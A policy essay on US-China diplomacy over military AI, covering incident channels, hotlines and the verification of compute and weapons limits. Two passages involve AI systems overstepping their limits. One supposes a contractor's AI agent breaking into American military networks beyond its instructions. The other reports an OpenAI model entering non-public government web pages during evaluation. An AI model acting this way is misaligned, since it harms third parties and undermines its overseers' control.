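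The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI for early warning, finding targets and drawing up options. If Chinese software combined satellite and radar readings to estimate a 98 per cent probability of an incoming attack, and Xi ordered a launch because of it, a human would still have made the decision. The pledge would rule out a system that retaliates without any human order, but China probably does not have one. The pledge also has no legal force, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

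### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They never scheduled a second round after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to talk, but neither government published an agenda.

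The next step came on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Erica Lonergan recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that American officials proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade negotiations and then adds one sentence about AI, without details.

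Trump received Xi at the White House four days later. The American fact sheet, which Lonergan quotes, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese statements have continued to use "AI".

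China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) places the sentence about human control among Xi's own remarks and does not present it as something Trump had accepted. The remarks also call for more dialogue and joint work against the misuse of AI, but do not mention an incident channel.

### Whether the dialogue has met

The White House promised that the "next exchange" would take place by November 2026. The word "next" suggests that it counted the September conversation in New York as the first. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary listed neither topic. A week after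 the speech, the governments had still not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of officials. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met in private. The public record shows that senior officials have discussed AI at least once, alongside trade talks, but not that the dialogue has begun regular work.

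### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The strongest claim about military AI comes from a television interview. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
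- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first promise covers every military decision that software makes, while the last covers only the start of a large operation. An army could therefore keep the last promise and still let software choose all the targets afterwards.

China's written account of the meeting contains none of the three. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This could cover weapons, but the article does not mention them. It attributes the statement to Xi alone, but says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

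Bessent was in Shenzhen and had little reason to invent the exchange. But he had just called it one of the trip's major achievements, and he may have presented a general remark by Xi as a firmer commitment. Or Beijing may have agreed in conversation but preferred not to publish anything that others could quote against the PLA. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If China's account of that meeting repeats the military wording, Bessent's version will be much more credible.

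Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, three terms would remain open.

| Term | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Major" | Starting a war or using nuclear weapons | Any attack that could kill people |
| "Involved" | An officer starts the operation | A person approves each target |
| "SI" | Only the most powerful new models | Any software that selects targets |

Under the narrow readings, the agreement allows the hypothetical PLA drone that searches Taiwan's coast for air defence launchers, because an officer sent it out, one launcher is a small target, and its image classifier is far simpler than the newest models. Under the broad readings, the drone could not fire until someone had approved an attack on that particular launcher. The PLA might also call each of 500 such attacks minor, though together they would amount to a major operation.

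The United States may not want the broad readings either. Two months earlier in Geneva, its diplomats reportedly helped delete a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI. Neither government has explained what it would do if it suspected the other of breaking the agreement. It could complain or stop restraining itself, but it could do either without an agreement.

### How an incident channel would work

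The incident channel is more practical because it would give officials a specific task. Neither government has published a procedure, but one would need roughly the steps below. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese contractor's AI agent goes beyond its instructions and breaks into the network that schedules American tanker aircraft.

1. **Detection.** The contractor notices what the agent has done, or American technicians find the intruder.
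2. **Assessment.** Chinese officials work out who runs the agent and whether anyone ordered the break-in.
3. **Decision to notify.** Someone senior enough decides whether to tell Washington.
4. **Message.** A duty officer sends the time of the incident, the network affected and what China is doing to stop the agent.
5. **Reply.** An American duty officer confirms receipt, passes the message to the commanders who are considering a response, and sends back questions.

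The third step is likely to be the hardest. To warn Washington, Beijing might have to admit to an espionage operation and reveal which network its agent had entered. An official who has watched colleagues disappear in purges may also wait for permission from superiors. If American commanders had to decide within six hours whether to treat the intrusion as preparation for an attack, a warning that took ten hours to approve would come too late.

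The message would also have to be believable. Words alone would be weak evidence during a crisis, because a government planning a real attack could call it an accident to gain time. American officials would trust the message more if China also shut the agent down and gave them enough technical detail to find every copy of it.

Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents both sides must report or what should happen after an alert. Without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to a summary by EconoTimes. A June 2026 incident shows how hard such criteria would be to write. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had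 accessed patients' records. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the incident was "serious", because it involved a private company and a third country and did little apparent harm. But the same behaviour on a Chinese military network might look like an American attack.

### Whether anyone would answer

The history of US-China hotlines is discouraging. The two countries set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake, and Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing.

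The two militaries agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, but China's defence minister refused to use it after the balloon incident in 2023. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotlines to China, they had rung for hours in an empty room.

The silence has several explanations. Chinese officials often cannot speak until the party leadership has settled on a position, so a call in the first hours may reach someone who cannot yet respond. The Pentagon suspects that Beijing also withholds contact as a punishment. Some Chinese officials argue that reliable hotlines would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast, since it could expect to resolve an accident by phone.

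The two militaries have managed to talk when they had time to arrange it. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to reassure him, and Li took the call. That month, defence officials from both countries also held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group. Zhou Bo, the retired PLA colonel, found it unusual that the meeting dealt openly with "crisis", since earlier talks had dealt with "accidents" (Zhou, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*).

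The purges have made personal contact of this kind harder. Liu Zhenli, who later held Li's post, spoke with Milley's successor in December 2023, when the two militaries resumed high-level talks. The party has since expelled Liu. The new AI channel grew out of talks between two economic officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, neither of whom commands forces. Unless the channel has its own link to both militaries, routing a warning about a weapon through civilian ministries could delay it.

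A written channel has a better chance of working than a telephone. A duty officer can acknowledge a message without negotiating, and the leadership can take longer to reply. The Washington–Moscow hotline began as a teleprinter link for this reason, and operators tested it every hour. Washington and Beijing could also exchange routine test messages. If Chinese officers stopped acknowledging them whenever relations worsened, the United States would at least learn before a crisis that it could not rely on the channel.

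### Lonergan's case that this is not arms control

Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that the September measures are confidence-building and not arms control. They would not restrain either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between the two, and neither government included a way to verify or enforce them. She recommends judging the measures by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and help them avoid accidental escalation.

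She made this argument on 6 November, two weeks before Bessent's interview. A rule against autonomy in major military actions would be closer to arms control because, like the 2024 nuclear pledge, it would limit how armed forces use a technology. But only one side has described this limit, in a television interview, with no agreed definitions and no way to check compliance. It cannot yet function as arms control, so her description still fits.

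Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance, but warns that the technology and politics are different now. Lawfare proposes two American-Soviet agreements as models for AI. The 1963 Hotline Agreement followed the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in translation. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The same applied if missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or suffered interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

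The 1971 agreement listed the events that required a warning, but the AI channel has no such list. Nuclear incidents are also easier to define. A missing warhead is clearly serious, while an AI agent found on a foreign network could mean a fault, a crime, ordinary spying or the start of a war. The Cold War agreements followed a crisis that had frightened both sides. Washington and Beijing have had no such crisis over AI, which may explain why they have agreed on a channel without settling how to use it.

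The comparison also shows that rivals can build confidence before they are ready to limit weapons. In 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline even though it had about 4,000 nuclear warheads and the United States had about 28,000. It accepted limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, when its forces were roughly equal to those of the United States.

### Why China talks about AI but refuses to discuss nuclear cuts

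China is now in a similar position, with about 620 warheads against an American stockpile of about 3,700. It argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's arms control chief, said that China would happily join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if Washington came down to China's level. In August 2025 the ministry called the demand that China join such talks "neither reasonable nor realistic".

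This is a reasonable objection to equal cuts. If each country gave up 500 warheads, China would have 120 left and the United States 3,200. It is a weaker objection to a ceiling, which could leave room for a smaller arsenal to grow, and an even weaker one to an exchange of warnings. China could keep using the argument for years, because even if it had 1,000 warheads in 2030, as the Pentagon expects, the present American stockpile would be almost four times as large.

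China also has a reason to avoid openness. A small nuclear arsenal survives partly because an enemy does not know where all of it is, so China would risk more than the United States by revealing locations or procedures. The same applies to AI in nuclear command, because accurately describing how Chinese software confirms an attack might show an opponent how to deceive it.

Talks about civilian AI carry less risk, and Beijing has its own reasons to want them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) that the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring about the May discussion. Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep powerful hacking tools to themselves while China's telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. But Lee adds that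 Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, which gives it a reason to avoid strict limits. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Xi's broader motive at the summit was to extend the trade truce and gain time.

Washington has similarly mixed motives. Bessent has argued that the United States can discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and he wants the rest of the world to adopt American practices. In June he said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also rejected global rules for AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump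 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Criminals and terrorists are therefore the easiest subject for both governments to discuss. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, recommends starting with them, and Bessent also focused on them in May. Cooperation could be useful, since a stolen model could harm either country. But Fudan University observes that this focus moves the talks away from military competition, so officials could hold productive talks for years without discussing the PLA's or the Pentagon's targeting software.

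### Two meanings of "constructive strategic stability"

Since May, both governments have used nearly the same phrase for the relationship they are building. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls it "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Chinese statements use the same expression, often shortened to "constructive strategic stability" (建设性战略稳定).

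*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Zongyuan Zoe Liu, 2026) compares the American and Chinese accounts of the May summit. In Washington, "strategic stability" often suggests reducing risks between rivals, and the White House attached the phrase mainly to trade deals and new boards for managing trade and investment. Foreign minister Wang Yi gave it much more political content, saying that stability requires the United States to respect China's "core interests" and its political system, and to keep competition within "proper limits". Taiwan was central to the Chinese account, but the American fact sheet did not mention it.

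Xi gave his own definition in September, describing a relationship in which cooperation is "the mainstay", competition stays within limits, the two sides manage their differences and "peace can be expected". By November, Xinhua was describing the relationship as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House formula from May did not include "respect", a word that Chinese diplomats often link to Taiwan. Xi had also asked Washington in September to "oppose" Taiwan independence, but according to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen only that the United States "does not support" it.

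Both definitions differ from the narrow nuclear one, which concerns reasons to strike first. A country could therefore claim to uphold "constructive strategic stability" while building more missiles or giving AI a larger role in early warning.

The difference could also affect the incident channel. Washington might regard an arms sale to Taiwan as separate from AI safety, while Beijing might decide that the sale had broken the basis of the relationship and stop the talks. Beijing suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States over such sales in July 2024. The planned action plan could reduce the danger if it required both sides to keep the channel open during political disputes. Without such a rule, China would be most likely to close the channel in a confrontation over Taiwan, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

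## Which limits could be checked and which could not

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a way to check any of their promises about AI, partly for political reasons. But even two governments that wanted strict limits on military AI would struggle to verify most of them. Rules about how drones behave near foreign ships would be much easier to check than rules about the drones' software.

### Why missiles are easier to count than software

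The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Missile silos take a long time to dig, and satellites can photograph the work. American inspectors could also visit a Russian base, choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The inspections worked for nine years, until the pandemic stopped them in 2020 and the war in Ukraine later kept them from resuming. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that this model can be adapted to three nuclear peers, even for missiles.

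Limits on AI would be even harder to check. Suppose a treaty banned drones that choose their own targets, and an American inspector examined 100 drones in a Chinese hangar. The PLA could copy different software onto all of them that afternoon. The drones might also use an image classifier that a civilian firm sells for traffic cameras, so finding it would prove little. To learn what the drones could do, the inspector would have to study their code and would then know how to fool them. The PLA would have good reason to refuse that access, as would the Pentagon if the roles were reversed.

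Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in checking limits on military AI. AI software with military uses will probably be on both civilian and military networks, and outsiders can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the ideal inspection as one that reveals only whether a state is complying. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to separate and both will be widespread.

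Limits on what large computing sites may run would be similarly hard to check. Inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium at a nuclear plant is, and weapons need much higher enrichment than most power reactors. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. Fujimoto (2026) still sees valuable precedents in the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including ways to distinguish permitted from prohibited uses. Those precedents are most useful for the physical parts of AI, such as chips.

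A tamper-resistant device might verify limits on military AI by checking what a chip is running without revealing the code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that such devices might one day work on drones. A state could stop the checks at any moment, for instance on the first day of a war. The checks might still continue in peacetime if both sides wanted them and each could respond in kind when the other stopped.

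### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

Many of the most detailed proposals come from an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019 and had met 14 times by June 2026. The two teams write separate glossaries so that each can see what the other means. The American one, Brookings (2024), says "meaningful human control" requires a well-tested weapon and properly trained operators who make informed decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. An outsider could examine the training manual but could not verify what an operator knew when approving a strike.

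Sisson opened the 2025 exchange, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, with a framework for deciding which causes of an AI-related crisis to tackle first. Kahl responded with a list of practical measures. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. He also wrote that states must be able to demonstrate human control, not merely assert it.

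Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), by Melanie Sisson and Fudan University's Jiang Tianjiao, contains separate American and Chinese proposals. Neither government has publicly endorsed them, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang wants the two countries to share a definition of meaningful human control, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

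The Americans tend to present practical steps as a way to build trust, while the Chinese experts put more weight on trust as a condition for success. Sun argues that technical agreements will stay fragile without trust. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he advises the two countries to build on principles they already share before "rushing into substantive military dialogues". His caution is understandable, but it could delay the measures that might create some trust.

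The table compares six proposals from this dialogue and from other research. The last column is a judgement about the two governments' interests, since neither has published its own.

| Proposal | What it limits | What a rival could observe | How a state could cheat | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Launches without a human order | Almost nothing | Build a secret automatic system | Both, at little cost |
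| No AI interference with nuclear command | Cyberattacks on nuclear networks | Some intrusions, but seldom who ordered them | Deny the attack or call it an accident | Both, but China more because its arsenal is smaller |
| Shared testing standards | Use of poorly tested weapons | Written rules and methods | Publish good rules and ignore them | Both, but the side with weaker testing learns more |
| Conduct rules for unmanned vehicles | Dangerous manoeuvres | Distance, speed and any shots fired | Blame a malfunction | Both, though Beijing may think the rules favour US patrols |
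| Advance notice of tests | Surprise | Large exercises | Leave out small or simulated tests | Both, but the side with poorer surveillance more |
| Monitoring of large computing sites | The amount or use of computing | Buildings, power use and chips | Hide sites or split them up | Depends on where the limit is set |

### Promises about nuclear weapons

The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is the hardest of the six limits to check, though probably the easiest to keep. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that China's "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves launch orders for Xi, who has little reason to give that power to a machine.

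Several proposals would make the pledge more useful. Breaking Defense (2025) suggests extending it to other nuclear powers and having officials work out how to implement and verify it. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, wants working-level expert talks on AI in nuclear operations. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and proposes breaking the decision process into steps to find the risks at each.

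Experts could then ask more precise questions, such as whether officers see satellite and radar readings separately before software combines them. Neither side could verify the other's answers, but a shared rule that both readings must stay visible to officers would address a real danger, and each country would have its own reasons to follow it.

A ban on interference with nuclear command would restrict something states may want to do, so its wording matters more. Kahl proposes that neither side use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. Sisson would require a human to initiate any AI-enabled cyberattack on it, and Jiang would forbid autonomous AI attacks on it. If an American officer ordered an AI agent to disable a Chinese missile warning network, the attack would break Kahl's rule but satisfy Sisson's and probably Jiang's. Chinese technicians would see the same intrusion whether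 or not an officer had ordered it.

Kahl's version is therefore easier to check, though investigators would still have to show that the attacker used AI. A ban on interference by any means would remove that difficulty, but both militaries might resist it because it would put useful wartime targets off limits. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary networks connect to them. Listing the protected networks would show an enemy where to strike, but without a list, an attacker could claim not to have known that a network was protected.

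Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that messages about a suspicious incident should include any signs of forgery and how confident officials are about who was responsible. Qi wants the exchange to establish whether the incident is real and spreading, and to leave blame for later. This could keep a suspected violation from starting a war, though it would not verify compliance with a ban.

### Rules about testing and behaviour

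Testing standards would be useful even though they are hard to enforce. Kahl proposes that the two militaries exchange testing principles and describe their procedures without sharing code. Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origins help because many standards and testing practices are already partly public, and governments can refer to them without revealing a classified programme.

China and the United States could agree to test drones under jamming and among civilian vehicles before using them. The PLA might sign and then skip the tests, but American forces would be no worse off. If it did the tests, its drones would be less likely to fire on an American ship by mistake. They would also be more effective in a war, so Washington would have to decide how much help to give. Sharing records of past errors would be riskier, because the other side could use a list of objects that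 a drone mistakes for a destroyer to make decoys.

Conduct rules are the easiest to check because each side can use its own radar and cameras. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their ships clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. A modern version might require unmanned boats to stay at least 500 metres from crewed ships. If an unmanned Chinese boat came within 200 metres of an American destroyer, both sides could record it, and nobody would need to know whether a person or a program had steered the boat.

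Kahl would also require a human to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's. Each side could see the other's drone fire, but not whether a human had approved the shot. A ban on unmanned vehicles firing at all in such encounters would be easier to check, but both governments might want an exception for self-defence, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

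Advance notice works best for large, visible events. A missile launch like China's July 2026 test in the Pacific, its third there, is very hard to hide. An exercise with several hundred drones would also be easy to see, so a rival could compare it with the notice. But a laboratory can test a new targeting program in simulation without anyone outside noticing. Notices would reduce the chance that one side mistakes an exercise for an attack, but neither side would learn much from them about how fast the other's software was improving.

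### Monitoring large computing sites

Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find and count than software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what known sites do and making sure there are no hidden ones. It describes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

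One method works like an audit. A site with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours over 100 days. The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If they can account for 23 million chip-hours, the operator could have used at most the remaining million for something prohibited. A treaty would work if a million chip-hours were too few to train a banned model.

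Much of this equipment does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most methods needed years of research. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if Beijing and Washington let them in.

Hidden sites are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to identify facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. But Epoch traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. This supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to follow chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Epoch focused on large, visible sites, though, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

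A state could hide chips under water, in a mine or in an ordinary factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that large underwater sites are feasible only under demanding conditions. Building them would require special pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, which foreign agencies could track. An ordinary industrial building is easier to disguise during construction but may be easier to detect afterwards.

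A state could also divide its chips among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers hidden groups of 16 to 2,048 chips. The largest would draw 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power for that to be under a fifth of their total. At the same power per chip, a group of 16 would draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. One PLA laboratory requested 16 H100 chips in 2025.

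According to the same study, a rational state cheats only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is smaller than the chance of escaping times the gain. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding a site, a penalty of about one-nineteenth of the gain would deter cheating, but if the chance is 10 per cent, the penalty must be nine times the gain. It is hard to imagine anyone imposing a penalty that large on China or the United States over 16 chips.

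Monitoring could limit the training of the next generation of large models, but it would do little about the models the PLA can already download or the small programs that guide drones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Under an equal ceiling on computing power, the United States would probably have to give up more, because it has far more to begin with. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to accept one. Inspections would also reveal how many restricted chips Chinese companies had obtained despite US export controls.

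### A game about restraint

When a state cannot check whether its rival is obeying a limit, it has to guess. A simple game shows how much the guess matters. Two states each decide whether to build a dangerous weapon, such as a drone that chooses its own targets. The game's numbers are invented, and a higher number is a better result for the state choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
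| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, the state gets 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from building. Holding back is better if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above two-thirds.

The threshold changes with the cost of misplaced trust:

- If holding back alone brings −2 instead of 0, because the rival's weapon could destroy the state's fleet, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.
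- If verification improves the 0 to 1, because the state discovers the cheating early enough to respond, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

Suppose American officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that the PLA is holding back, which is high enough that they should hold back as well. Then an analyst reports a purchase notice as if it described a finished weapon, and the officials lower their estimate to 60 per cent. At that level they should build, and Chinese officials who see the American weapon will lower their own estimate of American restraint. The two countries could end up with 2 each instead of 4 because the analyst misread a document. Too much trust is also dangerous, because a state that holds back while the other builds gets 0.

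The game leaves out a lot. Real states choose repeatedly, can build a little or a lot, and have to consider countries besides their rival. They seldom value the results equally, and their armed services and companies may push for weapons that the country would be better off without. Verification can also change the rival's behaviour, because a state that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat.

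The most important assumption is that each state prefers joint restraint to building alone. If building alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a state would always do better to build, even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Chinese experts disagree about whether the assumption holds. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, sees many features of a "security dilemma", in which states that want only safety make each other less safe. Qi thinks it is worse than that, because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their favour. If Qi is right, better information alone would not produce restraint, and an agreement would need penalties or a trade that made cheating less attractive.

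### Whether to negotiate now or wait

Some people conclude from China's progress that limits are urgent. Perry World House gives one reason an early agreement could last. Armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that remain unsettled for years, even though critics say AI changes too fast for treaties. There are also signs of interest in Beijing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call that year for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". This is only weak evidence that China would accept a military limit, because Xi did not offer to restrain the PLA and MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for international limits.

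Others want the United States to build a larger lead first. Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, note that international cooperation might be unnecessary if chip controls and strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, because Washington could then control the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while. This argument is weaker now that the best Chinese models are only months behind. It also applies only to the most advanced models, and the PLA can build dangerous drones with much older ones.

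In the game, Chinese progress affects the American decision in two opposite ways. It makes holding back alone more dangerous, which by itself raises the threshold from 67 to 80 per cent. It also makes a race more dangerous. If the payoff when both build falls from 2 to 1, that change by itself lowers the threshold from 67 to 50 per cent. Together, the two changes raise it to 75 per cent, so in this example restraint becomes somewhat harder to justify even though an agreement would be worth more.

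A larger American lead could make misplaced trust less dangerous for Washington, which would then need less certainty that China was complying. But it might also tempt Washington to keep building without an agreement, and China would have more to fear from holding back. Beijing already refuses to discuss nuclear cuts while its arsenal is much smaller than America's, and it might treat military AI the same way. Waiting for a larger lead therefore makes most sense if Washington expects to dictate terms, and there is little evidence that China would accept them.

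Much of this dispute disappears for measures that require little sacrifice. Suppose that following a conduct rule alone is no worse than having both sides ignore it, so that the 0 in the table becomes a 2. Holding back is then better if there is any chance that the rival will do the same. A captain who keeps an unmanned boat 500 metres from a Chinese ship loses almost nothing if a Chinese captain does not do likewise. The United States could agree to such rules now, whether its lead is growing or shrinking. The same is largely true of notices for big exercises and a basic exchange of testing methods.

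The case for waiting is stronger with a ban on drones that choose their own targets, because neither side could verify it and jamming gives both a military reason to build them. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, according to the South China Morning Post. Scientists could probably define the thresholds, but for most military software neither country could tell when the other had crossed one.

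Even governments that want to delay burdensome limits have a reason to start verification research now. The audit methods and tamper-resistant devices may take years to develop, and each side will want to try to defeat them itself before trusting them. If Washington and Beijing wait for a crisis before starting this research, they may want a limit but have no way to check it.
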